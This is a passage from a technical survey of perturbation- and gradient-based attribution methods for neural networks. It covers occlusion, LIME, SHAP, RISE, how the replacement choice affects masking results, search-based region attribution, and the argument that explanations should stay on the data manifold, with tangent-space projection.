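$$A_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

Two small networks show where this view goes wrong. Both have the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), and removing a feature means setting it to 0. The first network outputs 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise. Removing either feature lowers the output from 1 to 0, so occlusion gives each feature an attribution of 1. The attributions sum to 2, although the output is only 1 higher than at the baseline. The second network outputs 1 when at least one feature is present, like the saturated network in the earlier sections. Removing either feature leaves the output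 at 1, so occlusion gives each an attribution of 0. Similarly, a photograph of two greyhounds might keep its label whichever dog one covers, and occlusion would then attribute nothing to either dog.

### LIME

One remedy is to remove several parts at once, in many combinations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, do this with LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. For a photograph, LIME first divides the picture into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. It then draws random masks, each a list $z'$ with a 1 for every patch to keep and a 0 for every patch to replace with grey. The network computes a probability $f(z)$ for each masked picture $z$. Finally, LIME fits a linear model $g$ that predicts these probabilities from the masks, by minimising

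$$\sum_{z,\,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\big)$$

Here $D$ is the distance between the original picture $x$ and the masked one, so masked pictures closer to the original count for more. The width $\sigma$ determines how quickly their influence falls with distance. To keep the explanation short, LIME selects a fixed number of patches, such as ten, and fits weights only for those, which it uses as the attributions.

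Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models for which they knew which words determined each prediction. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees to classify book and DVD reviews as positive or negative, limiting each model to at most ten words per review. LIME found more than 90% of the words the models used. A gradient method like that of Baehrens and colleagues, applied to a smooth approximation of each model, found far fewer. Removing words one at a time did much worse on the decision trees than on the logistic regressions, because removing one word often didn't change a tree's prediction.

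LIME also revealed a classifier that made correct predictions for bad reasons. The classifier distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy, but LIME's explanation of one prediction highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. On web pages about the same two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was 57.3%.

In another experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, first without and then with LIME explanations. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25. Some of the change may have come from the extra time with the pictures, since no comparison group saw them twice without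 explanations. But the increase in students who mentioned snow was large, and the explanations did highlight the snow.

LIME cannot explain some behaviour in terms of which patches are present or absent. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The linear model may also fit badly if the network is strongly non-linear near the input, although users can check the fit on the sampled masks. Because the masks are random, the result can vary between runs. Ribeiro and colleagues consider the method fairly robust to this, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns against overlooking the uncertainty in LIME explanations.

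The width $\sigma$ is harder to justify. In the two-feature networks, when the width is very small, only the original input and the masks with one feature missing affect the fit. A linear model with a constant term fits these three points exactly, and its weights equal the occlusion results, which are (1, 1) when both features are needed and (0, 0) when either suffices. A very large width gives all four masks equal influence, and the weights become (½, ½) for both networks.

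### Shapley values and SHAP

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, takes its summary from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley studied how to divide a payoff among players who earned it together, when each player's contribution depends on who else has already joined. His solution was to let the players join in every possible order and average what each one adds. With features as players, the attribution is

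$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The bracketed term is the change in output when feature $i$ joins the features in $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

Two features can join in two orders. If both are required, the second to join adds 1 and the first adds 0. If either is enough, the first adds 1 and the second adds 0. In both cases, each feature adds ½ on average over the two orders. The amounts added in any order sum to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, so Shapley values, which average these amounts over all orders, satisfy completeness. Shapley proved that no other rule combines completeness with three other properties: interchangeable players receive equal shares, a player who never adds anything receives zero, and each player's share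 in the sum of two games is the sum of that player's shares in each game.

An exact calculation requires all $2^d$ outputs, so people usually estimate the values. One way is to draw a random order, start from the baseline, add the features one by one and record how much each changes the output. Averaging these changes over $m$ random orders gives an estimate whose typical error is proportional to $1/\sqrt{m}$. With 50 regions, 100 orders take about 5,000 evaluations.

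KernelSHAP, the version for arbitrary models, uses a regression like LIME's instead. It replaces the closeness weight with one that depends only on $s$, the number of features present:

$$\pi(s) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{s}\,s\,(d-s)}, \qquad 0 < s < d$$

The linear model must also match the output exactly when all features are present and when none are. Lundberg and Lee showed that if the regression includes every mask, its coefficients are the Shapley values. KernelSHAP therefore avoids LIME's arbitrary kernel width, but it still has to estimate the coefficients from a sample of masks.

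RISE, from Petsiuk and colleagues in 2018, summarises random masks more simply. The attribution of a pixel is the average score of the masked pictures in which that pixel remained visible. For the two networks, the methods give:

| Method | Both features needed | Either feature suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| LIME, very small width | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| LIME, very large width | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
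| SHAP | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| RISE, half the features kept at random | ½, ½ | 1, 1 |

All these figures summarize the same four outputs, so the methods are consistent with each other about what the network does. Shapley values are the natural choice for dividing up the score, but they don't show a difference that matters in practice. Removing one feature changes the first network's output, while the second network's output changes only if both features are removed.

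### No input means "absent"

In the examples so far, 0 stood for an absent feature. This is reasonable for word counts, since a review without the word "excellent" is still an ordinary review. But an image network needs a value for every pixel, and no pixel value means "nothing here". Covering the dog in a photograph with a grey square removes the dog but adds a grey region with four sharp edges. Replacing the dog with blur, noise or pieces of other pictures also adds new features to the image.

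LIME and SHAP make the problem worse by removing many parts of the input at once. A photograph with half its patches greyed out resembles nothing in the training set, so training did not determine what the network should do with it. Bluecher and colleagues argued in 2024 that the change in output may then come from the mask rather than the loss of the object. They propose judging what replaces the removed parts by how confident the network remains in the original class, because strange inputs tend to lower that confidence.

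One can treat the replacement as part of the question, as with the baseline of Integrated Gradients. The question is then how the prediction changes when grey squares replace the dog, which is not what someone who asks what the dog contributed wants to know.

Covert and colleagues list several alternatives. Some methods train a separate model for each set of features, or train one model to handle missing features, but the resulting explanation may not apply to an existing network that wasn't trained this way. Others replace the missing features with generated content or average over their possible values. These values can be drawn without regard to the remaining features or chosen to fit them. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two approaches give the same result only if the features are independent.

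### How much the replacement matters

Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, measured the effect of these choices using a network that detects floods by labelling each pixel of a satellite radar image as water or background. They trained and tested it on about 450 images from eleven floods. They then replaced the contents of each patch of an image in turn and scored the patch by the average fall in water probability across the pixels outside it that the network had labelled as water. A positive score means the patch supported the prediction, and a negative score means it counted against it.

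One study compared five replacements for an image patch: the darkest value in the image channel, the average background value, a random constant based on the surrounding pixels, a patch from another image, and the patch's own pixels, shuffled. In one group of images, mostly of wide rivers and larger bodies of water, three of these replacements gave different signs for the same network and patch size.

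| Replacement | Water patches | Background patches |
|---|---|---|
| Darkest value | mostly positive | mostly positive, and higher |
| Average background value | positive | negative |
| Shuffled pixels | negative | positive |

The maps differ because each replacement adds something different to the image. Water looks dark in radar images, so the darkest value creates something like false water on land and mainly disturbs the background. The average background value makes water look like land. Shuffling a patch keeps its brightness but destroys its spatial arrangement, so across the dataset it mostly highlights shorelines and narrow rivers. Random constants and patches from other images gave maps similar to those from the background average, because most of the dataset is land.

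Schlegel and Hänsch also varied the patch size, using squares of 8, 32 and 128 pixels on images of 512 by 512, as well as superpixels. Larger patches produced larger scores, but a large square over a narrow river combines the effects of water and land in a single number. No replacement was generally more faithful in a test that deletes the highest-ranked patches, and that test also requires choosing what to put in their place.

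These results come from one network on one task, and radar images are unusual because a constant value can look exactly like one of the classes. The researchers also grouped the images partly by their scores under the average background, so sign differences between groups are expected. The reversal within a group is stronger evidence. Explanations of ordinary images can be similarly sensitive. Schlegel and Hänsch cite a 2025 comparison by Pihlgren and Främling in which the methods used to divide the image and sample the masks could affect the results more than the choice of attribution method.

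### Separating lasting effects from passing ones

If part of the response to masking is a reaction to strange inputs, it would help to separate that part out. You (2026), in *DECAF*, proposes a way to do this by comparing two versions of an input that differ in one factor, such as the same animal in front of two backgrounds. Both versions start from a common uninformative picture, for instance a heavy blur, and the method reveals them gradually in matching steps. At each stage $t$, it records the difference between their scores:

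$$r(t) = q(x^+(t)) - q(x^-(t)), \qquad d = r(1)$$

where $d$ is the difference between the complete pictures. If $d$ is large enough to matter, differences with the same sign as $d$ count as evidence and differences with the opposite sign as contradiction. If $d$ is close to zero, all differences along the way count as fragility. Suppose the score for "dog" is 0.3 higher with the first background in the complete pictures. A difference of 0.2 halfway through is then evidence, and a difference of −0.2 is contradiction. Had the final difference been practically zero, both would be fragility. The three amounts sum to the total size of the response.

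A test of DECAF used 72 image classifiers and ImageNet-9, a set of photographs in nine broad classes whose backgrounds can be swapped. The test compared cases in which the total response was almost equal but the classifiers behaved differently in separate checks, such as whether a new background changed the predicted class. The largest of the three components matched a behaviour the classifier showed in 96.4% of these cases, compared with 35.0% for the total response alone.

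That comparison makes the method look better than it is, because a single total gives no basis for choosing among three labels, so 35% is about what guessing would achieve. When You grouped all cases by the size of the response, the average score for identifying a behaviour rose from 0.517 to 0.677, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The evidence component was also slightly worse than the final difference $d$ alone at detecting reliance on the background, scoring 0.930 against 0.960. Fragility was more useful. It scored 0.878 at finding pairs with almost no final difference that were still sensitive to other changes in the background, compared with 0.433 for the total response.

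In the result most relevant to removal methods, the paper changes only how the pictures appear. It compares a gradual transition from blur to the full picture with revealing the picture region by region, which produces images more like those of occlusion or LIME. With the region-by-region procedure, total response and contradiction each grew by a factor of about 1.8 and fragility more than quadrupled, but evidence hardly changed. Rankings of the classifiers by total response barely agreed between the two procedures, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.26, compared with 0.86 and 0.77 for rankings by evidence. Much of what a masking method measures can therefore depend on the masks. The paper adds that fragility alone does not show whether unrealistic inputs are the cause, since a classifier close to a decision boundary could react in the same way.

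### The cost, and searching for the best regions

Removal methods do not need access to the network's internals, but they must run the network many times. In You's ImageNet-9 tests, occlusion took 49 evaluations per image and RISE took 256, while Integrated Gradients took 16 forward and 16 backward passes. In 2016, LIME took about ten minutes to explain one prediction of the Inception image network. Hardware is much faster now, but models are also larger.

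Some researchers now spend these evaluations on a search instead of random masks. They divide the picture into regions and look for the order in which revealing them restores the score fastest. A good set of regions $X$ should be sufficient, meaning that the score is high when only $X$ is visible, and necessary, meaning that it is low when only $X$ is hidden. With $G(X)$ as the score when only $X$ is visible and $U$ as the set of all regions, one objective that combines the two is

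$$F(X) = G(X) + G(U) - G(U \setminus X)$$

Greedy search tries every remaining region at each step and keeps the one that raises $F$ most, so doubling the number of regions roughly quadruples the number of evaluations. *PhaseWin* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of evaluations by working in phases. Each phase tests all remaining regions once and accepts the best. The algorithm shortlists regions with gains close to the best, holds those in the middle for the next phase, and drops the weakest. It then re-tests only regions near the top of the shortlist, until their gains become too small.

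They evaluated the search on 5,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs per network and divided each photograph into about 50 regions. The insertion score is the average class probability as regions are added back in the chosen order, so higher is better.

| Method | Insertion, CLIP ViT-L/14 | Evaluations | Insertion, ResNet-101 | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.440 | not given | 0.465 | not given |
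| Integrated Gradients | 0.421 | not given | 0.506 | not given |
| RISE | 0.636 | 5,000 | 0.608 | 5,000 |
| Greedy search | 0.824 | 1,736 | 0.793 | 1,744 |
| PhaseWin | 0.799 | 872 | 0.767 | 908 |

PhaseWin keeps about 97% of greedy search's score on both networks with about half the evaluations. On a third network, CLIP RN101, it keeps 92%. The large lead over the other methods is weaker evidence of faithfulness than it seems, because the search chooses regions using the same kind of masked pictures as the insertion test. If masks affect the network's output in strange ways, the search will choose regions that benefit from those effects, and they will score well on the test.

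Researchers had justified greedy search by analogy with problems of diminishing returns, where each addition is worth less as the set grows and greedy choices are provably close to the best. Gu and colleagues prove that this justification fails for $F$. The definition of $F$ implies that $F(X) + F(U \setminus X)$ is always $2G(U)$, so diminishing returns for a growing set would mean increasing returns for its complement. Both can hold only if every region adds a fixed amount regardless of the others, which would make a search unnecessary. For their own guarantee, they assume that the regions form blocks and that nearly all the gain comes from the first region in each block. If the number of blocks stays fixed, the computation grows only in proportion to the number of regions. The assumption is plausible for a picture with a few distinct objects, but hard to verify for a particular network.

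Building a set one region at a time can also miss combinations. If the search measures only sufficiency and the network needs two regions together, neither helps on its own. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, which instead searches for a whole set of fixed size. It samples many sets, keeps those with the highest scores, makes their regions more likely to be picked in the next round and repeats. The researchers applied it to two models that answer questions about pictures, using benchmark cases in which the models wrongly claimed to see an object. A single mask corrected 94% of the errors for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 96% for LLaVA-v1.5-7B. The masks therefore control the answers, although a different mask of the same size might have worked as well.

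## The view that an explanation must follow the data manifold

Some researchers hold that an explanation should use only the network's responses to realistic inputs and to changes that keep an input realistic. Their main argument is that training does not determine the network's other responses. Removal methods rely on the network's scores for masked photographs, and Integrated Gradients relies on its scores for blends of two pictures, but both kinds of image are rare in training.

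### Slopes that training leaves open

Suppose the hypothetical lender records each applicant's income and tax, both in tens of thousands, and tax is always 0.4 times income. All applicants then lie on a line through the origin in the direction (1, 0.4). Two linear models could score them:

$$f_1 = 0.1 \times \text{income} \qquad\qquad f_2 = 0.5 \times \text{income} - 1 \times \text{tax}$$

An applicant with an income of 10 and tax of 4 scores 1 under both models. The models also agree on every other applicant, because tax is always 0.4 times income and 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, so data from real applicants cannot distinguish them. But their gradients are (0.1, 0) and (0.5, −1), so tax appears to be irrelevant in the first model and to count heavily against the applicant in the second.

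The gradients differ by (0.4, −1), which is at right angles to the line. Projecting a gradient $w$ onto the line's direction $u = (1, 0.4)$ removes this difference:

$$\mathrm{proj}\,w = \frac{w \cdot u}{u \cdot u}\,u = \frac{0.1}{1.16}\,(1,\ 0.4) \approx (0.086,\ 0.034)$$

The result is the same for both models, since $w \cdot u$ is 0.1 in each case, but the tangent fraction is 0.93 for the first gradient and 0.08 for the second. Only one of the two directions is off-manifold in this example, whereas a 10-dimensional manifold in a space of 1,024 pixels has 1,014 off-manifold directions.

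Ordinary training does not remove the undetermined part. In a linear model, each training step changes the weights by a multiple of one input or by a weighted sum of several. All the inputs lie on the line, so the weights can only move parallel to it. If they start at random values of (0.3, −0.2), they end at about (0.197, −0.241). The data determined the part of these final weights that lies along the line, and the remaining (0.110, −0.276) is left over from the starting values.

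Something similar happens in a deep network to pixels that never vary. Suppose a corner pixel is 0 in every training image, and the first layer has separate weights for each pixel. Each update to the corner pixel's weights is proportional to its value, so they keep their random starting values, and the input gradient at that pixel is a mixture of random numbers. Two common practices weaken the effect. Convolutional layers use the same weights at every position, and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, gradually shrinks weights that receive no updates from the data.

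*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) describes the off-manifold components of the gradient as essentially random and as a source of noise in explanation maps. This could explain the speckle within a single saliency map, which the shattering of gradients between inputs does not explain.

Leftover starting values are probably an incomplete explanation for the gradient's off-manifold part, because real manifolds are curved. A direction that is off-manifold at one image may be tangent to the manifold at another, and training on the second image then affects the slope at the first. Bordt and colleagues tracked the fraction of the gradient that was tangent to the manifold while a network learned to classify digits. The fraction started at chance level, rose quickly in the first steps and then fell as the network fitted the labels more closely. Leftover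 starting values cannot explain the later fall. Training either added slope in off-manifold directions or flattened the score along the manifold, and the fraction alone does not show which.

### The extension theorem

Anders and colleagues prove that the same freedom exists for curved manifolds and non-linear functions. Let $S$ be a smooth, closed $k$-dimensional manifold in $d$-dimensional space, and let $f$ be any smooth function on $S$. At each point $x$ of $S$, choose any vector $v(x)$ at right angles to $S$, as long as it varies smoothly from point to point. Then a smooth function $F$ exists on the whole space such that, for every $x$ in $S$,

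$$F(x) = f(x) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \nabla F(x) = \nabla_S f(x) + v(x)$$

where $\nabla_S f$ is the gradient of $f$ within the tangent space. The values on the manifold therefore fix the tangent part of the gradient and nothing else.

The proof constructs $F$ directly. Around any point of $S$ one can use coordinates $s$ that run along the manifold and coordinates $y_1, \dots, y_{d-k}$ that measure displacement away from it. In that neighbourhood, let

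$$F(s, y) = f(s) + \sum_i v_i(s)\, y_i$$

On the manifold every $y_i$ is zero, so $F$ equals $f$, but the slope of $F$ in direction $y_i$ is $v_i$. In the lending example, $f_2$ is $f_1$ plus the quantity 0.4 × income − tax, which is zero for every applicant. The last step blends the formulas from different neighbourhoods using smooth weights that sum to 1. Blending does not change the chosen gradient, because all the formulas agree on $S$ and the slopes of the weights sum to zero.

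It follows that a network's predictions on realistic inputs put little constraint on its gradient. Take any target attribution $h(x)$ and scale it and the gradient so that their entries lie between −½ and ½. There is a function with the same values as the network on the whole manifold whose gradient $\nabla F$ satisfies

$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\big(\nabla_i F(x) - h_i(x)\big)^2 \;\le\; \frac{k}{d}$$

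Anders and colleagues write the bound as $d/D$. Each of the $k$ tangent directions adds at most 1 to the sum of squared errors, and the other directions add nothing because $F$ can match the target there. Similar results hold for Input × Gradient and one version of relevance propagation.

The bound is informative only if $k/d$ is well below 0.25, because on this scale a vector of zeros is already within 0.25 of any target. For ordinary MNIST digits, $k/d$ is 0.02 if the manifold has 13 dimensions and 0.19 if it has 152, and published estimates include both. The theorem shows only that such functions exist, and training might never produce one by accident. However, someone could produce one deliberately, and Anders and colleagues confirmed with image classifiers that they could make explanations misleading while hardly changing the predictions.

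### Projecting onto the tangent space

Their remedy is to keep only the part of the explanation that the data determine. If $q_1, \dots, q_k$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the tangent space at $x$, the projected explanation is

$$\hat h(x) = P\,h(x), \qquad P = \sum_{i=1}^{k} q_i\, q_i^{\top}$$

Any two networks that give the same outputs on the manifold have the same projected gradient explanation. Anders and colleagues projected the maps of image networks that had similar outputs but very different gradients. The projected maps looked alike and were considerably less noisy than the originals.

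The $q_i$ are hard to find. One method takes the input's nearest neighbours in the training set and fits the flat $k$-dimensional plane that lies closest to them. This works only if the neighbours are small deformations of the input, so Anders and colleagues used it for MNIST and for FashionMNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing. The photographs in CIFAR-10 are too far apart, so for these they trained an autoencoder and calculated how its decoder, the part that rebuilds images, responds to small changes in the compressed code. The $k$ directions in which the image changes most give the tangent space. This took about 48 hours on four graphics processors, and they describe the same task for ImageNet as computationally demanding and challenging.

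Tangent directions also take up a lot of storage, roughly 30 GB for about 2,700 photographs of faces in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025). Researchers are still looking for better ways to estimate these directions from neighbouring points, and *Robust Tangent Space Estimation via Laplacian Eigenvector Gradient Orthogonalization* (2025) proposes an alternative to fitting a plane to each neighbourhood.

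A generative model can also remove the off-manifold part without an explicit projection. *How to Guide Your Flow* (2026) proves this for a model that turns noise into images by following a continuous flow. If $J$ is the matrix of rates at which the finished image changes with the model's current state, then

$$J^{\top} v = J^{\top} v_{\parallel}$$

for any vector $v$ with tangent part $v_{\parallel}$. Every small change that the model can make to its output is tangent to the manifold, so a component at right angles to the manifold has no effect on the product. The paper uses this to steer image generation and does not test it on explanations. The product is also a vector in the model's internal coordinates, so it does not assign values to pixels.

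Even a perfect projection depends on the choice of units, which the data do not settle. For the applicant with an income of 10 and tax of 4, multiplying the projected gradient by these values gives contributions of 0.86 for income and 0.14 for tax. If the lender records tax in thousands, the direction of the line becomes (1, 4), the projected gradient becomes (0.006, 0.024), and the contributions become 0.06 and 0.94. The models and applicants are the same, but changing the units changes which directions are at right angles to the line. Projection makes the two models agree by dividing the credit between features that always change together, and the units determine the shares. This matters less for images, because all pixels use the same scale.

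### Do aligned attributions explain more?

Anders and colleagues care about the tangent space because it makes explanations stable. Bordt and colleagues go further, claiming that attributions are more "structured and explanatory" the better they align with the tangent space. A tangent attribution points towards another plausible image, so a person can see what the change means, whereas one at right angles to the tangent space points towards an image that means nothing to people.

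To test this, they needed images whose tangent spaces they knew exactly. They trained an autoencoder with a 10-number code on MNIST, and a separate classifier to label its output. They then decoded random codes into images, labelled them, and kept mostly those the classifier was confident about. The resulting dataset, MNIST32, has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. A small convolutional network classified the test images with over 99% accuracy.

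The average tangent fraction was 0.31 for this network's gradient and 0.40 for Input × Gradient, compared with 0.1 for a random vector. The gradient is therefore clearly related to the data, but most of it is off-manifold. The square of a vector's tangent fraction is the share of its squared length that lies in the tangent space, which is about 10% for a fraction of 0.31 and 16% for 0.40.

Bordt and colleagues report that Input × Gradient, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad all had higher fractions than the plain gradient on all six of their image sets, although they also say that SmoothGrad brought no improvement on MNIST32. Input × Gradient had the highest fraction on MNIST32 and CIFAR-10, while SmoothGrad had the highest on handwritten letters, chest X-rays and photographs of the retina. When they repeated the MNIST32 experiment ten times from scratch, the order stayed the same in nine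 runs, and in the other no method beat the gradient.

These comparisons are less certain outside MNIST32 because, for photographs and medical images, the researchers replaced each picture with an autoencoder's reconstruction and estimated the tangent space from the same autoencoder. For the X-rays, they also give a chance level of 0.20, but the dimensions they report, 7,168 for the manifold and 57,344 for the images, imply 0.35. A level of 0.20 would be right if they stored each grey image as three colour channels. Otherwise, the X-ray attributions may be no better aligned than chance.

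A higher tangent fraction is also hard to interpret for Input × Gradient. Multiplying by the picture removes all attribution from black pixels, most of which are background that realistic changes to a digit don't affect. The same multiplication would probably raise the tangent fraction of random noise, so some of the improvement may come from the picture rather than the network.

### What people saw in the maps

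When Bordt and colleagues split MNIST32 attributions into a tangent part and an orthogonal part, the tangent parts had visible structure, often in plausible places. For an image of a 3, the regions that would turn it into an 8 had negative attributions. The orthogonal parts were scattered spots.

They then showed pairs of maps to 30 students without mentioning explanations or manifolds. Most of the students had no experience with machine learning. In one task, the students chose which map better highlighted the object in a CIFAR-10 picture. In the other two, they chose which of two MNIST32 maps was more structured. The students could also answer that the maps were similar.

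| Comparison | Tangent fractions | Chose the less aligned map | Chose the more aligned map | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: gradient or Input × Gradient | 0.27 and 0.43 | 36 | 217 | 47 | 300 |
| MNIST32: orthogonal or tangent part | 0 and 1 | 0 | 580 | 20 | 600 |
| MNIST32: two attributions for one image | 0.32 and 0.38 | 143 | 315 | 142 | 600 |

The third task is the best evidence for the link between alignment and visible structure, since students noticed an average difference of only 0.06. The near-unanimous second result is less informative because projection turns any vector into a combination of the changes that the decoder can make to a digit, and these changes look like strokes. Only the CIFAR-10 task tested anything close to explanation, and there the better aligned map had been multiplied by the picture. A map that highlights the object also may not show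 what the network used, since the wolf classifier, for example, relied on snow.

Bordt and colleagues themselves show that alignment isn't sufficient. A random vector from the tangent space also looks structured, but it contains no information about the network and would stay the same if someone replaced all the network's weights with random numbers. They conclude that an attribution must be related to both the network and the data, so alignment is at most a necessary condition.

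They also used the remove-and-retrain benchmark, which deletes the highest-ranked pixels from the images, trains a new network on what remains and measures how far accuracy falls. On MNIST32, ranking pixels by how closely each one aligned with the tangent space gave better results than any of the attribution methods, even though that ranking does not use the network. The tangent space was a good guide to which pixels matter because digits vary mainly in ways that distinguish them or change their shape. The researchers note that the ranking would fail for images that also contain irrelevant objects, because those vary too.

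### Why accuracy does not bring alignment

There is a reason to expect tangent gradients from an ideal classifier. Suppose that realistic images scatter slightly around the manifold, and that the scatter has the same form for every class. The density of class $i$ at an image $x$ is then a factor $h(r)$, which depends only on the distance $r$ from the manifold, times the density of the class at the nearest manifold point $x_M$. The overall density contains the same factor, which cancels:

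$$\log\frac{p(x \mid i)}{p(x)} = \log\frac{h(r)\,p(x_M \mid i)}{h(r)\,p(x_M)} = \log\frac{p(x_M \mid i)}{p(x_M)}$$

A small step perpendicular to the manifold changes $r$ but not $x_M$, so it leaves this ratio unchanged. By Bayes' rule, the ratio equals the log-probability of the class given the image, up to a constant. If a classifier gets these log-probabilities right on and near the manifold, their gradients lie in the tangent space.

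Classifying every realistic image correctly is a weaker condition, and Bordt and colleagues prove that it does not guarantee alignment. For any number of dimensions above one, they construct a manifold and a two-class problem that a classifier solves with zero test error. The classifier's gradient lies in the tangent space for more than 49% of the data and at right angles to it for more than 49%. The classifier is an idealised two-layer ReLU network of unlimited width that separates the classes by the widest possible margin. Wide networks tend towards such solutions under certain kinds of training, and a simulation with an ordinary two-layer network gave a similar split.

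The manifold in the proof is a closed curve. About half its length runs along the first coordinate, between about −½ and ½, and the rest runs along other coordinates. A point's class is the sign of its first coordinate, and on the data the network's gradient always points along that coordinate. The gradient is therefore tangent to the curve on the first kind of segment and perpendicular to it on the second, except on the small part of the curve where the corners are rounded off.

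The example supports the claim that accuracy does not guarantee alignment, but it also counts against requiring alignment. The perpendicular gradients identify the one coordinate that determines the class, which most people would accept as a correct explanation. Projecting them onto the tangent space gives a vector of zeros, because moving along that part of the curve does not change the score. The projected gradient correctly shows that no small realistic change matters, but it does not explain why the input belongs to its class and not the other. The plain gradient has the same problem in a saturated region.

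Training a network for greater alignment may reduce its accuracy. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) reports an alignment score of 0.175 and a test accuracy of 96.53% for a standard face classifier. A second classifier, trained to align its gradients, had a score of 0.339 and an accuracy of 93.75%. The comparison covered only one pair of networks and did not test whether the second gave better explanations. Bordt and colleagues had found that adversarial training also raises alignment.

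### From meaningful to perceptually aligned

The claim became more modest between versions. In 2022, Bordt and colleagues asked when gradient-based methods give "meaningful explanations" and proposed alignment as "a necessary criterion". In the shorter workshop version of 2023, they asked when explanations are "perceptually-aligned" and proposed alignment as "a criterion". Both versions report the same tangent fractions and user-study counts, but only the longer 2022 version includes the theorem.

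The new wording fits the evidence better, since the students mostly judged how structured the maps looked. It also makes the result less relevant to why the network gave its output. A network might rely on a pattern that looks like static to people, in which case a structured map would be misleading. According to the 2022 version, attributions without a meaningful relationship to the data are not explanations, "even if they were highly salient to the model". Someone who wants to know what the network computes has no reason to accept that restriction.

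In practice, the restriction also depends on how well the manifold is estimated from other inputs. If $k$ is too small, the projection deletes realistic directions, and if $k$ is too large, noise remains. Autoencoders also tend to lose fine detail. Suppose a classifier relies on a faint watermark in many training photographs, but the autoencoder does not reproduce it. The projected explanation would then omit the watermark, even though it is part of the real data.

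### Paths that follow the data

The same idea applies to Integrated Gradients, whose straight path passes through unrealistic pictures. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2024), in *Manifold Integrated Gradients*, replace it with a path along an estimated manifold. They train a variational autoencoder, a type of autoencoder that also learns how its codes are distributed, and find the codes of the baseline and the input. A straight line between the two codes would already give more natural intermediate pictures, and an earlier method by Jha and colleagues uses one. But equal steps in the code can change the picture by very different amounts, so Zaher and colleagues measure a path $\gamma$ by how far the picture itself moves. If $G$ is the decoder and $J_G$ its matrix of derivatives, the length is

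$$L(\gamma) = \int_0^1 \big\lVert J_G(\gamma(t))\,\gamma'(t) \big\rVert\, dt$$

The method searches for the shortest such path, decodes the points on it into pictures and integrates the classifier's gradients along the path these pictures form. Like every path method, it satisfies completeness, so the attributions add up to the difference in score between the two ends of the path. Both ends are decoded pictures, however, so if the decoder does not reproduce the original photograph exactly, the attributions leave out the difference in score between the photograph and its decoded copy.

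Zaher and colleagues avoid this gap by training their classifiers on decoded pictures. They used photographs of 37 pet breeds and 102 kinds of flower. In one example, the score rose quickly along the straight path and then stayed flat, while along the curved path it rose gradually as a dog's features took shape. They compared the methods on infidelity and maximum sensitivity, both of which are better when lower. Infidelity is the average squared error when using attributions to predict how changes to the input affect the score. Maximum sensitivity is the largest change in the attribution when the input moves slightly.

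| Method | Infidelity, pets | Infidelity, flowers | Sensitivity, pets | Sensitivity, flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 7.65 | 15.26 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| BlurIG | 6.41 | 12.19 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 4.30 | 9.81 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Manifold Integrated Gradients | 1.86 | 3.46 | 0.17 | 0.21 |

The differences are large, but the set-up favours the new method. The classifiers learned only from the autoencoder's pictures, so paths made of such pictures suit them better than they would an ordinary network. The lower sensitivity may also come partly from the autoencoder. As Zaher and colleagues point out, it removes noise, so slightly different inputs can reach the classifier as nearly the same picture.

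A path on the manifold also doesn't resolve the underdetermination. In the lending example, the straight path from (0, 0) to the applicant at (10, 4) stays on the line of realistic applicants, yet Integrated Gradients still gives attributions of (1, 0) for the first model and (5, −4) for the second. The path determines where the method takes gradients, but each gradient still includes an off-manifold part, which cancels out of the total but changes each feature's share. Projecting every gradient before integrating gives (0.86, 0.14) for both models. These attributions still sum to 1, because the path itself runs in a tangent direction, but they still depend on the units.

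Choosing a baseline is also difficult under this view. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that scores near zero and contains no signal. Realistic photographs always contain some signal, so a black image does not qualify as one. Zaher and colleagues wanted to use black and white baselines, but their autoencoder could not reproduce them cleanly, so they added black and white images to its training data. The path from a black image to a picture of a dog then counts as on-manifold because the researchers added the black image to the data. If images lie on separate manifolds, as Brown and colleagues argue, the path must still pass through images that are neither black nor of a dog.

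Simpson, Costanza and colleagues (2025), in *Tangentially Aligned Integrated Gradients for User-Friendly Explanations*, instead replace the arbitrary choice of baseline with a rule, using the tangent space to construct a baseline whose attribution aligns with that space. But when a baseline is selected for high alignment, a high tangent fraction is no longer independent evidence that the explanation is good, and users may find the comparison with that baseline hard to interpret. Henry, Ruget and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Guided Integrated Gradient Method for Attribution*, still list user-defined baselines and noisy gradients from saturated regions among the main weaknesses of path methods.

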